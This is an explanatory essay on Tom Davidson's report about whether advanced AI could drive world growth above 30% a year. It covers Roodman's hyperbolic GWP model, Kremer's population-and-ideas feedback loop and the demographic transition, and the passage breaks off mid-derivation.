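# Economic history and the ideas feedback loop in Tom Davidson's report on explosive growth

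## What the report asks and why it sets the bar at 30% growth

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) is a research report by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. It examines how likely the world economy is to grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times its recent pace, at some point before 2100. Davidson calls this explosive growth. The main text runs to about 30 pages, and much longer appendices cover objections, the mathematics of particular growth models and the reasoning behind Davidson's probabilities. Several economists reviewed drafts, and Open Philanthropy published the reviews of those who agreed.

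Open Philanthropy funds work on risks from AI alongside other causes, and how much it should spend on AI risks depends partly on how soon very powerful AI might arrive. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, had drafted a forecast that put the chance of "transformative AI" at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that drives the world economy to grow at roughly 20–30% a year. Strong grounds for expecting growth of about 3% a year until 2100 would therefore be strong grounds for doubting that transformative AI will arrive this century. Davidson set out to see whether economics provides such grounds. He concluded that it does not, and that explosive growth this century is plausible but far from certain.

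One of the main arguments for that conclusion is historical. For thousands of years, more people produced more ideas, such as better farming techniques, which raised output and so fed more people, who produced still more ideas. Davidson calls this the ideas feedback loop and credits it with speeding up growth over the long run. Around 1880, people in the richest countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose, a change called the demographic transition. Extra output then raised incomes but no longer increased the population, so the loop broke and growth in those countries soon stopped accelerating. If AI systems could do human work, an economy could use its output to build more workers. This could restore the loop, and growth could accelerate again.

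Davidson also argues that many models economists designed to explain the steady growth since 1900 predict explosive growth if capital, meaning machines and other equipment, can replace human labor. He adds that even someone who trusts none of these models would be rash to rule out another rise in growth, because growth has risen a great deal over history for reasons nobody fully understands.

### Gross world product, growth rates and doubling times

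Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It equals population multiplied by average income, since what buyers spend becomes somebody's income. A world of 100 people who each earn 10 has a GWP of 1,000, which doubles if either the population or the average income doubles. Historically, population and income have both grown, but in very different proportions at different times, and much of the argument about long-run growth concerns the switch from one kind of growth to the other.

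Growth compounds. An economy of size 100 that grows 3% a year reaches 103 after one year and 106.09 after two, because the second year's 3% applies to the larger amount. Growth at a constant percentage rate g is called exponential, and the economy doubles every ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years, or about every 23 years at 3%.

In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate itself rises. Suppose an economy grows at 1% a year until it doubles, then at 2% until it doubles again, then at 4%. The first doubling takes 70 years, the next takes 35 and the one after that about 18. For decades, such an economy can look almost identical to one growing at a constant rate, and then the two diverge. A forecaster who fits a constant rate to the recent past will expect 3% growth to continue, while one who fits a rising rate to a longer past will expect much faster growth.

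### Where the 30% comes from

The threshold comes from an analogy with earlier economic revolutions. In Filan's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra described transformative AI as software with as much impact on the world as the industrial or agricultural revolution. Cotra defined that impact as growth ten times faster, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Cotra deliberately left open whether one program or many would bring this about. The aim was to describe the size of the effect without getting into disputes over what counts as intelligence.

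Davidson's threshold is at the top of Cotra's range. An economy growing at 22% a year would have transformative AI by Cotra's definition but would fall short of explosive growth by Davidson's. In the blog post that accompanied the report, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson gets the number by asking whether growth could be ten times faster than its recent rate of about 3%, and he doesn't derive it further. The number has no special significance in the growth models either. Where they predict that growth will rise without limit, it passes 20%, 30% and 40% in turn, so 30% is best read as a round number that indicates the scale of change.

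Davidson points out that electrification in Britain and the United States, which took from about 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. Going from the first commercial mobile phone in 1983, which cost about $10,000 and offered half an hour of talk, to some 3.5 billion smartphone users in 2021 would have taken four. "Ten times" slightly overstates the difference. Because growth compounds, an economy growing at 30% a year doubles in 2.6 years, about nine times as fast as one growing at 3%. Davidson adds that such growth could be good or bad, depending on its effects on people and the planet.

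The report defines its 30% threshold in two ways. In the summary, the threshold is 30% annual growth in GWP, so a single year above it would be enough. In Appendix G, where he sets out probabilities, Davidson counts only growth in GWP per person and requires a period above 30% that begins before 2100 and lasts more than ten years. Using output per person instead of total output makes little difference while population grows slowly. If population rises 1% a year, 30% growth in GWP is almost 29% per person. The duration matters far more, because ten years at 30% multiply output nearly fourteenfold, which a brief boom could not do. Appendix G also has a separate category for growth per person between 5% and 30% that lasts more than 20 years, so growth can accelerate greatly without counting as explosive and still be far outside what rich countries have experienced in modern times.

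GDP, the national counterpart of GWP, may also be a poor measure of the change that Cotra and Davidson have in mind. It weights each good by its price, and goods become cheaper as they become abundant. Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed the report, gave the example of an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine in 2018. Such productivity gains have barely raised GDP, because farming has shrunk from about half of the economy to a couple of percent. Computing power per dollar has long improved by more than 30% a year, also with little effect on GDP. If a sector takes 2% of spending and its output grows by 30%, it adds only 0.6 percentage points to overall growth. Benjamin Jones sees this as a reason to doubt that AI will produce explosive growth at all. It also means that AI could transform medicine, entertainment or research while measured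 growth stayed below 10%.

It is also unclear whose consumption counts. In reply to Benjamin Jones, Davidson distinguished growth in human consumption from growth in a wider measure that also counts consumption by AI systems and robots, and thought the wider measure could plausibly keep growing at 30% for longer. Cotra's more recent statements do not depend on GDP in the same way. According to the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Cotra sees a meaningful chance of as much change in the next 23 years as in the last 10,000.

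### Is 30% too far outside experience?

No large economy has sustained growth anywhere near 30% a year. China, the usual example of very fast growth, averaged about 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, partly by adopting technology that richer countries had already developed, which countries at the technological frontier cannot do. Many people consider this reason enough to dismiss the idea of explosive growth.

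Davidson replies that the same reasoning would have failed in the past. In the data he uses, GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The table compares these rates with those discussed in the debate about the future.

| Annual growth | Where the figure arises | Doubling time | Size after 25 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | World, first passed around 5000 BCE | about 2,300 years | 1.01 |
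| 0.3% | World, first passed around 1400 | about 230 years | 1.08 |
| 3% | World, first passed soon after 1900 | 23 years | 2.1 |
| 9.5% | China, average for 1979–2018 | 7.6 years | 9.7 |
| 20% | Lower end of Cotra's definition | 3.8 years | 95 |
| 30% | Davidson's threshold | 2.6 years | 706 |

Someone in 1400 who assumed growth would never exceed the fastest rate on record would have been wrong by a factor of ten, and so would someone in 5000 BCE. The dates are loose (Davidson writes in an appendix that growth had never exceeded 0.3% as late as 1750), but the point holds for any reasonable choice of dates. Past growth rates are a poor guide to the maximum possible rate, and a forecaster who gave almost no probability to growth outside the past range would have been badly surprised.

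The reply gives much less support to the idea that another tenfold rise is due. Two such rises are weak evidence of a pattern, and the earlier one took about 6,000 years and the later one more than 150, even on the shorter dating. On these figures, a forecaster who predicted in every century that growth would not rise tenfold within the next 80 years would have been right every time. Davidson grants that reaching 30% by 2100 would be a faster tenfold rise than any before it. He answers that these rises have been taking less and less time, so expecting the next one to take centuries would repeat an old mistake. That answer works only if whatever sped up the earlier rises is still operating or could start again, which we cannot establish from the growth figures alone.

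Benjamin Jones objected to using the ratio between growth rates before and after industrialization. If growth before the industrial era was 0.3%, the rise to 3% was tenfold; if it was 0.03%, the rise was a hundredfold; and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite and could be used to justify any future growth rate. On this view, history firmly shows that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson accepted that the ratio is sensitive to uncertain ancient figures and said that this made the argument less attractive. But he pointed out that an economist using the additive rule in 1600 would have seen growth rise by only about 0.3 points and would have dismissed the 3% that eventually came. He also suggested counting only growth rates that societies kept up through several successive doublings of GWP, which excludes arbitrarily low starting points. Both rules look weak after this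 exchange, because the additive rule has already failed and the multiplicative rule's successes depend on data that nobody can check closely.

Benjamin Jones was also troubled by what 30% growth would mean in practice. With income per person doubling every two and a half years, people would be about 1,000 times richer after 25 years (about 700 times at exactly 30%). American incomes today are only about 100 times the level needed to avoid starvation, so a single generation would see gains ten times as large as those of all previous history. Davidson thought this comparison was overstated, because before 1500 most technical progress supported more people and left incomes nearly flat. He preferred to describe ten years of explosive growth as a century's worth of recent progress. Benjamin Jones accepted the correction and said that 30% growth for a limited period, such as a decade, seemed more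 plausible than sustained 30% growth, which would multiply income by 250 billion over a century.

### What economists and forecasters expect

When Davidson wrote, the most thorough survey of economists' long-run expectations was by Christensen and colleagues (2018). They recruited growth experts through peer nominations and asked each for a median and several other percentiles of average annual growth in GWP per person up to 2100. A normal curve fitted to the combined answers has a mean of 2.06% and a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points. Every expert gave average growth above 6% less than a 10% chance. Davidson called this the most compelling evidence against explosive growth to come from mainstream forecasting.

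Davidson also had reservations about the survey. The respondents rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, where 5 meant having studied the subject without specializing in it. They saw growth data only for 1900–2000, and nothing about the longer acceleration or mechanisms such as AI that might restart it. The survey didn't ask about outcomes they considered less than 10% likely, and people tend to give ranges that are too narrow for uncertain quantities.

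Explosive growth as Appendix G defines it does not require growth to average 30% up to 2100, which would lie 25 standard deviations above the survey's mean. Ten years at 30% and 70 years at 2%, for example, average about 5% a year. The fitted curve still gives an average that high only a roughly 0.3% chance, and this figure depends on a tail of the curve that the experts were never asked about.

The survey predates the recent surge in AI, but some economic analysis from 2026 still points to modest effects. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. Spread over two decades, that adds less than one percentage point a year to growth. Chad Jones, whose models of long-run growth Davidson draws on, has considered much faster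 change. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) describes the fastest of Chad Jones's scenarios, in which growth rises to 13% by 2040. At that rate an economy doubles in under six years, faster than China's did during its boom, but growth still falls short of both Cotra's definition and Davidson's. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because the blogger thinks automation will come earlier than Chad Jones allows.

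## Ten thousand years of growth data and Roodman's model

The historical argument rests largely on one series of GWP estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2019. David Roodman, then Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, assembled the series and fitted a growth model to it. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the series starts at $1.6 billion a year and ends at $73.6 trillion, both in 1990 dollars. The table shows some of his figures, with average growth rates calculated from them.

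| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person | GWP (billions) | Annual growth since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $400 | $1.6 | |
| 1 CE | 168 | $467 | $78 | 0.04% |
| 1000 | 265 | $453 | $120 | 0.04% |
| 1500 | 438 | $625 | $274 | 0.17% |
| 1820 | 1,042 | $712 | $741 | 0.31% |
| 1913 | 1,793 | $1,543 | $2,767 | 1.4% |
| 1950 | 2,528 | $2,104 | $5,318 | 1.8% |
| 2019 | 7,620 | $9,663 | $73,640 | 3.9% |

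Up to 1820, population grew 260-fold while income per person less than doubled. The growth rate hardly changed during the first millennium CE and then rose in every later row.

### Where the early figures come from

The first figure, for output in 10,000 BCE, is a guess at the population, 4 million, multiplied by $400, which the economic historian Angus Maddison took to be a subsistence income. For population between 10,000 BCE and 1400, Roodman used a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. They assured readers that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often," which Roodman (2020) quotes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a less technical account of the same work.

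Maddison also supplied incomes for the years 1 and 1000 and from 1500 onward. To fill the gaps before 1500, Roodman assumed that income rose and fell with population, so the early GWP series is close to a population series in different units. This assumption sometimes gets the direction of income changes wrong. In the series, average income falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although European incomes are thought to have risen after the Black Death.

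Published estimates of ancient population rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of their accuracy, because authors have copied and adjusted one another's figures. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the sources of an influential earlier study by the economist Michael Kremer. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Kremer and Roodman both relied on the McEvedy and Jones atlas for this period. To account for this uncertainty, Roodman borrowed error margins from a database built for climate research, which were ±100% for 10,000 BCE, ±75% for the year 1, ±25% for 1700 and ±1% for 2000. He then gave the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones.

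### One equation for all of history

Decades before Roodman, in 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted an accelerating curve to 2,000 years of world population data and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman thinks they chose the date as a joke. The curve stopped matching the data long before then, because population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half.

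Roodman applied the same kind of curve to GWP, which has slowed less than population and which he considers a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate. Without its random element, his equation is:

growth rate = sY^B + δ

Y is GWP. The constant s combines the share of output that people reinvest with how well that investment works. δ is negative and stands for depreciation, the gradual loss of productive capacity. B determines whether growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. If B is zero, growth is exponential, and if B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster and growth is hyperbolic.

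Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of GWP then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The estimate of δ is so small that δ matters only for the ancient economy.

Roodman added random shocks to this equation, using mathematics that economists had developed to price stock options. If a plague shrinks the economy in the model, growth continues from the smaller size, and nothing pulls output back to its earlier trend. The same equation can therefore produce very different histories. In one of 20 simulations that began in 10,000 BCE, output exploded before 3000 BCE, while in others it had not done so by 5000 CE. The random shocks also let Roodman assign probabilities to possible explosion dates and check whether each historical data point lies within the range the model would have predicted.

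Simulations of Roodman's model that start from the GWP of 2019 reach infinite output in a median year of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that they never reach it is about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output a possibility rather than a near certainty. Davidson calculated from the same model that the median first year with growth above 30% is 2043. These estimates don't account for the chance that the model's equation is wrong.

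### Why the forecast depends on today's growth rate

The dates are so close because hyperbolic growth accelerates very quickly near the end. If we ignore δ and the random shocks, output becomes infinite 1/(B × g) years after growth reaches a rate of g. At 10% growth, that is 1/(0.55 × 0.10), or about 18 years. At 30%, it is about six. Growth therefore takes only 12 years to rise from 10% to 30%.

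The result depends heavily on the starting rate. For an economy as large as the world's in 2019, Roodman's equation gives growth of 7.1%, which would rise to 30% in about 20 years. Actual growth was about 3%, and starting from that rate, the same equation takes about 55 years to reach 30%. Roodman's forecast is so early largely because it begins with an immediate jump to more than twice the observed growth rate. The jump occurs because predicted growth depends only on the size of the economy, so several decades of slower growth than the model predicts count as bad luck and don't affect the forecast for the next decade.

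To remove the jump, Davidson built a variant he calls the growth multiplier model. It divides history into periods in which GWP grew by a fixed factor, 60% in his preferred version, and calculates how much the growth rate changed from each period to the next. If growth went from 2% to 3%, for example, the multiplier is 1.5. To project the future, the model starts from the current growth rate, picks one of these historical multipliers at random, applies it to the next period and repeats the process. On average, the growth rate has risen by about 40% per doubling of GWP, so the variant keeps the acceleration.

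This moves the median date for explosive growth from 2043 to 2082 and widens the 80% range from 2034–2065 in Roodman's model to 2035–2870 in Davidson's. Davidson also tried giving less weight to old data, because ancient growth may have little to do with modern growth. In his preferred version, an observation from 1820 counts about half as much as one from 2000, and one from 3000 BCE about a quarter as much. The median is then 2093, with a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never comes.

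Davidson considers Roodman's dates too early. He considers his own somewhat too late, because his variant never allows growth to recover toward its longer trend, and he does not take the exact figures seriously. His results also depend on measuring changes in growth as ratios, a choice at issue in his exchange with Benjamin Jones. Davidson notes that measuring them as differences in percentage points would put explosive growth much later.

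### How well the equation fits

After fitting, most of the observed GWP figures lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of Roodman's simulations. This is impressive for an equation with four adjustable numbers, but the test is lenient because the model was fitted to those same figures. Roodman also ran a stricter test, in which he fitted the model only to the figures before a given date, simulated the period that followed and compared the results with what happened.

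GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations based on data up to 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used for those simulations included earlier industrial growth. All four observations from 1990 onward were between the 20th and 30th percentiles. No single error is extreme, but if the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random, and here they come in runs. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the longer record implies.

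Growth has slowed before and later recovered. It was slow between 200 BCE and 1000 CE, and the world economy did not grow at all between 1200 and 1400. Davidson points out that the recent slowdown is shorter in years but larger in economic terms, since GWP has grown by a factor of 5.4 since 1970, compared with only 1.7 between 200 BCE and 1000 CE. In Roodman's model, a 5.4-fold increase should have made growth about two and a half times faster. On his own figures, growth fell from about 5% a year in the 1960s to 3.6% in the 2010s.

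The richest countries fit the model even less well. In Davidson's reading, their growth has accelerated very little since about 1900, while their economies grew 10 to 15 times larger. He thinks fast catch-up growth in poorer countries has partly hidden this in the world total. Rich countries also devoted a rising share of their resources to research over that period, which should have sped growth up. When Roodman fitted the model to French income per person, every observation after 1870 fell below the median prediction. Davidson attributes the slowdown mainly to the demographic transition. Without some such explanation, the slowdown would be a good reason to think the old pattern has ended.

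Errors in the ancient data have little effect on the forecast. When Roodman divided the oldest GWP figures by about 2.7, with smaller changes to later ones, the median date of infinite output moved from 2047 to 2050. Multiplying instead of dividing gave 2043. Growth was certainly much slower in the distant past than it is now, and a model of this type will forecast acceleration from almost any data with that feature. Davidson therefore accepts that although bad data hardly change the model's predictions, they weaken the evidence that it is right. He thinks the true growth rate could have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600.

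### A long acceleration or a single step?

If growth was roughly constant until 1600, the data may show a single step change rather than a long acceleration, with growth rising from a low rate to a high one over a few centuries around the industrial revolution. Roodman's statistical tests firmly reject constant growth throughout history, but they do not distinguish the step-change view from the hyperbolic model, since both imply that growth was not constant.

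Davidson refitted both models to parts of the series to see how much their results depend on the contrast between the ancient and modern figures. The dates below are the median first years of explosive growth.

| Data used | B in Roodman's model | Roodman's model | Growth multiplier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–2020 | 0.55 | 2043 | 2093 |
| 1000–2020 | not given | 2091 | 2082 |
| 1600–2020 | not given | 2171 | 2117 |
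| 1800–2020 | 0.03 | 2213 | 2302 |
| 10,000 BCE–1600 | 0.18 | 2951 | 2166 |

B is 0.55 for the full series but much lower for the data before 1600 and the data after 1800 taken separately. The high value for the full series comes largely from the difference between the two eras, as one would expect on the step-change view. The earlier data still show acceleration, with a B of 0.18. The standard error is only 0.02, which would rule out constant growth if the figures were reliable. But the estimate is also unstable, and B rose to 0.50 when Davidson started the early series in 5000 BCE instead of 10,000 BCE. He warns that Roodman's model fits the short modern series poorly and that small technical changes could move its projected dates by decades.

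Garfinkel made the most detailed case against a long acceleration, after examining several sets of population estimates, including some that archaeologists derived from radiocarbon dates. Garfinkel found "approximately nothing" to show that the modern rise in growth continued an older hyperbolic trend, and judged a one-off transition at least as consistent with the evidence. The better-grounded data sets were weakly in tension with the hyperbolic view. Garfinkel concluded more broadly that we know very little about growth before modern times.

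The early evidence that growth accelerated is fragile. On Roodman's figures, population doubled about every 1,900 years between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, and about every 1,100 years from then until 1500. But if the population in the year 1 was 50% larger than the atlas estimates, which is well within the error margin, the doubling times become about 1,700 and 1,900 years and the acceleration disappears.

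Replying to Garfinkel's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration, but he thought that discarding them should mostly return us to whatever we believed before seeing them. He also had little trust in the radiocarbon estimates. He considered a smooth but noisy acceleration the simpler hypothesis, because a series of separate growth rates needs more adjustable numbers, and he argued that growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, the one period with decent data. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries would also look like acceleration while it was under way, so we can't use the data since 1500 to decide between the two hypotheses. This seems right, and the dispute then depends mostly on how much weight one gives to simplicity and how much to historians' accounts of what changed.

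Roodman also replied, objecting that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in proportion to the size of the economy, which means a B of 1, although any B above zero leads to infinite output. Garfinkel accepted this. Roodman granted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that those episodes may all be over.

Even if growth did come in steps, another step could follow. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2000 that history is a series of growth modes, each with its own roughly constant doubling time. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* gives Hanson's doubling times as about 900 years in the farming era and about 15 years since the Second World War. Another speedup of the same proportion would cut the doubling time to three months. Hanson's own extrapolation was even shorter. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, by Open Philanthropy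 co-founder Holden Karnofsky, quotes his conclusion that within a century the world could enter a mode with a doubling time of two weeks or less.

Karnofsky calls this a reasonable best guess but sees no strong reason why growth modes should follow any regular pattern. Two earlier transitions, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry, are too few to estimate the date or size of a third with any confidence. Davidson finds the step-change view plausible, and says that anyone who uses it to rule out explosive growth would have to explain why growth stepped up before but could not do so again. That is a fair demand of someone who assigns explosive growth a probability near zero, but unlike the hyperbolic model, it gives no reason to expect such growth by 2100.

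### Does predicting infinity discredit the model?

Output cannot become infinite, and some critics take this as proof that hyperbolic models are wrong. Robert Solow, whose model predicts growth at a steady rate in the long run, joked that it is one thing to say a quantity will eventually pass any limit and another to say it will do so before Christmas.

Davidson replies that a theory can fail in extreme conditions and still work in ordinary ones. He thinks this one would fail once people are using the available physical resources as well as possible. Growth accelerates because people reinvest output in ways that raise future output, but past that point further investment achieves little and the acceleration fades. Explosive growth could happen before then. The problem does not arise in some of the models he reviews. In one by the economist William Nordhaus, full automation of production makes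 the growth rate rise without limit, but output is finite at every date.

The objection therefore depends on how close the limits are. In Roodman's equation, growth reaches 30% when GWP is about 14 times its 2019 level. If growth instead starts from the actual 3% and rises by 46% with each doubling of GWP, it reaches 30% when GWP is about 66 times its 2019 level. Physical limits would rule out 30% growth only if they stopped the economy before it reached that size. Ten years of 30% growth would then multiply GWP by nearly 14 more.

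Roodman argues that the infinity is artificial partly because the equation treats innovation as a continuous flow that spreads around the world instantly, whereas real inventions take time to develop and adopt. Allowing for delays removes the infinity but still permits enormous growth. Roodman also simulated an economy that uses up natural resources as it expands. Output shot up as before, but then resources collapsed and output fell to zero. He regards this as an illustration, since people in the simulation cannot change their behavior as resources run short. For him, the main lesson of the infinities is that an economy whose growth depends on its own size is unstable and could crash as well as explode.

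## How population and ideas drove each other, and why that stopped

In Roodman's equation, growth rises with the size of the economy, but the equation doesn't explain why. The ideas feedback loop is a possible explanation. It builds on a difference between ideas and machines that the economist Paul Romer set out in 1990. Any number of factories can use the same solar panel design at once, while a machine or a worker can only be in one factory at a time. Economists therefore call ideas non-rival.

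If a country doubles its factories, machines and workers, it can double its output without new ideas, because the new factories can use the old designs. If its technology also becomes twice as productive, output quadruples. Economists call it increasing returns when doubling all the inputs more than doubles output. Land weakens the effect, since nobody can double it. But if doubling machines and workers on the same land multiplies output by only 1.87 (2^0.9), doubling technology as well multiplies it by 3.7, so returns are still increasing.

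Increasing returns speed up growth only if the inputs grow along with output. Davidson calls an input accumulable if its stock grows faster when output is higher. Machines are accumulable because people invest part of output in them. For most of history, the ideas feedback loop made population and technology accumulable too. If people reinvest a fixed share of output, and doubling every input quadruples output, then doubling the inputs also quadruples the yearly additions to them, so their percentage growth rate doubles. Growth keeps accelerating unless new ideas become harder to find fast enough to cancel the gain.

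### Kremer's model

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this reasoning into a model of world population. In Davidson's notation, its two equations are:

output: Y = A·p^α·W^(1−α)

new technology per year: δ·A^φ·p^λ

A is the level of technology, p is population and W is the fixed supply of land. Output rises by α% when population rises by 1%, and 1 − α is land's share. If λ is 1, twice as many people make twice as many discoveries. φ describes how the level of technology affects further progress. At φ = 1, a constant population improves technology by the same percentage every year, while below 1 each further percentage gain takes more research. δ is a constant unrelated to the depreciation term in Roodman's equation.

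Kremer also assumed that income per person always returns to subsistence level. When technology improves, the population grows until the extra people have used up the gain, as Thomas Malthus argued in 1798. Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested this idea on data up to 1500 CE and found that neither better land nor better technology had a statistically significant effect on income per person. Their result supports the part of the loop in which ideas lead to more people, but it does not show whether more people produced more ideas.

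Acceleration follows from these assumptions with a little algebra. If income per person, Y/p, is constant, then A must rise in proportion to p^(1−α), because technology has to make up for the growing scarcity of land. Dividing new technology by existing technology gives technology's growth rate, δ·p^λ/A^(1−φ). Replacing A with p^(1−α) shows that growth varies as

p^(λ − (1−α)(1−φ))

Growth therefore accelerates when λ is greater than (1−α)(1−φ). Davidson's technical appendix derives this condition correctly but misprints the rearrangement that follows it. The right-hand side of the condition multiplies the scarcity of land by the difficulty of research. If land is unimportant, even a small improvement in technology supports many more people, so it matters little if research is very hard.

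Chad Jones found that φ = 0.5 fitted very long-run data best. With that value, λ = 1 and α = 2/3, the exponent is 0.83, so each doubling of population raises the growth rate by about 78%. Nicholas Bloom, Chad Jones and two coauthors estimated a much more pessimistic φ of −2.1 in 2020, using American data for 1930–2015. At that value, with λ still 1, each doubling of technology multiplies the number of researchers needed for the same percentage growth by 8.6. Acceleration then requires α to exceed about 0.68, so with α = 2/3 the growth rate falls by about 2% with each doubling of population.

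That α comes from a land share of one third, which Kremer considered generous. He reasoned that landlords in sharecropping contracts usually took less than half the crop, and that even extremely poor economies provide clothing, shelter and food processing. With a land share of one tenth, each doubling of population would raise growth by about 61% even at φ = −2.1. The model therefore allows acceleration under most plausible values, but a reader who accepts both the highest land share and the most pessimistic view of research can reject it.

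Kremer considered whether technological growth could have sped up without any contribution from population by setting λ to zero. To match the historical pattern, φ would then have to be about 4, and each doubling of technology would make it grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth showed nothing like that acceleration.

A more common objection is that populous countries have often been poor and technologically backward. Kremer's model applies to all the people who can share ideas, however slowly, rather than to single countries. In his example, Belgium was richer than Zaire because it was better at using technology, most of which other countries had invented. He also allowed for the possibility that poverty makes people less inventive. If land's share of output is one third, a larger population would reduce total invention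 only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income.

### Five regions cut off from one another

Kremer found that population growth had been roughly proportional to population for most of history, but this finding depends partly on unreliable estimates of ancient populations. He also devised a test that depends much less on them. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several inhabited regions. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that began with more people should have had better technology when Europeans reconnected them around 1500.

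Kremer ranked the regions by land area, assuming that larger regions had begun with proportionally more people. The order matched their technology exactly.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | The most advanced |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | Farming, cities and elaborate calendars |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and polished stone tools |
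| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | No boomerangs, fire-making or bone tools |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | Inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the island was isolated |

If initial population had no effect on technology, the four regions still inhabited in 1500 would have a one in 24 chance of falling into this order. Including Flinders Island lowers the chance to one in 120. Tasmanians had even lost the skill of making bone tools, which archaeologists have found in Tasmania from earlier periods.

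This is suggestive, but five cases are too few to separate the effect of population from that of other factors that vary with land area. Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have had more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia, which might alone explain why Australians did not take up farming. Larger landmasses tend to have more such species as well as more people, so either explanation would lead us to expect much the same ranking. The odds of 1 in 120 are evidence against pure chance, but they don't help rule out this alternative explanation.

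The model also predicts quantities less accurately than ranks. When Kremer set it to match population density in the Old World, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometer in the Americas, about a sixth of his estimate of the actual figure. He could raise the prediction to about 0.2 by assuming a larger starting population and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region. Davidson counts the ranking as evidence for the loop but lists assessing it more closely among his questions for further research. Garfinkel doubts that new ideas were the main driver of growth before the industrial revolution.

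### Why richer people had fewer children

As the demographic transition spread from the richest countries to most of the world, population stopped being accumulable, meaning that more output no longer led to more people. Roodman cites United Nations figures showing that average births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in 1950–55 to 2.47 in 2015–20.

The loop may have brought about its own end. In the fuller version of Kremer's model, population takes time to respond to higher income and can grow only so fast. As technology accelerates, it eventually outruns population, and income per person rises well above subsistence. Kremer assumed, from modern evidence, that population growth rises with income up to a point and then falls as income rises further.

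Chad Jones's 2001 model derives a similar pattern from how people divide their time between producing goods, doing research and raising children. At very low incomes, a small rise in productivity lets people survive on less work, so they have more children, and fewer people die. At higher incomes, an hour spent on children costs more in lost wages, so people choose to work more and have fewer children. Births eventually fall faster than deaths, and population growth declines to a minimum rate that Jones specified in advance. Growth in technology and income then stabilizes as well. To reproduce the suddenness of the industrial revolution, Jones also had to raise the share of income paid to researchers at certain dates. He interpreted these increases as the effect of institutions such as patents and property rights.

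Oded Galor and David Weil proposed a different cause in 2000. In their model, faster technological change makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and educate each of them better. At first this speeds up progress further, because educated people have more ideas. Later the fall in births dominates and growth settles at a steady rate. Parents have fewer children if growth rises above that rate, which slows it again, and more if it falls below.

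These models show that a long acceleration followed by steady growth is consistent with the ideas feedback loop. They are weaker evidence that falling birth rates ended the acceleration, because economists built them to explain a pattern they already knew. The timing does fit, since growth in the richest countries stopped accelerating soon after their birth rates began to fall.

### Fewer children or harder research?

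Ideas might instead have become so hard to find in the twentieth century that growth would have stopped accelerating regardless of birth rates. Davidson tests this explanation with a version of Roodman's model in which output depends on technology, capital, labor and land. People reinvest part of that output in each input except land.

Roodman's model measures research input as a share of output, such as money for laboratories and salaries, whereas Kremer's measures it in people. Research difficulty in Roodman's model, φ_A, is therefore on a different scale from φ. Bloom and his coauthors had estimated research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. To convert their estimate of φ to his model, Roodman divided spending by consumer prices instead. These rose more slowly than wages, so research input grew faster for the same progress, and φ = −2.1 became φ_A =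 −3.

Growth accelerates in the model when the following quantity is above zero:

φ_A + (1 − φ_A) × (combined exponent of the accumulable inputs other than technology)

To see where the condition comes from, suppose φ_A = −3. Research spending must then grow four times as fast as technology to keep technology growing at a steady rate. Research spending is a share of output, so output must also grow four times as fast. If technology improves by 1%, output rises by 1% directly, and then by more as people invest the gains in more capital and, if labor is accumulable, more workers. When capital and labor have a combined exponent of 0.9, output eventually rises by 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10%. This is more than the 4% needed, so growth accelerates. If only capital is accumulable, with an exponent of 0.4, output rises by only 1.7%, so growth does not accelerate.

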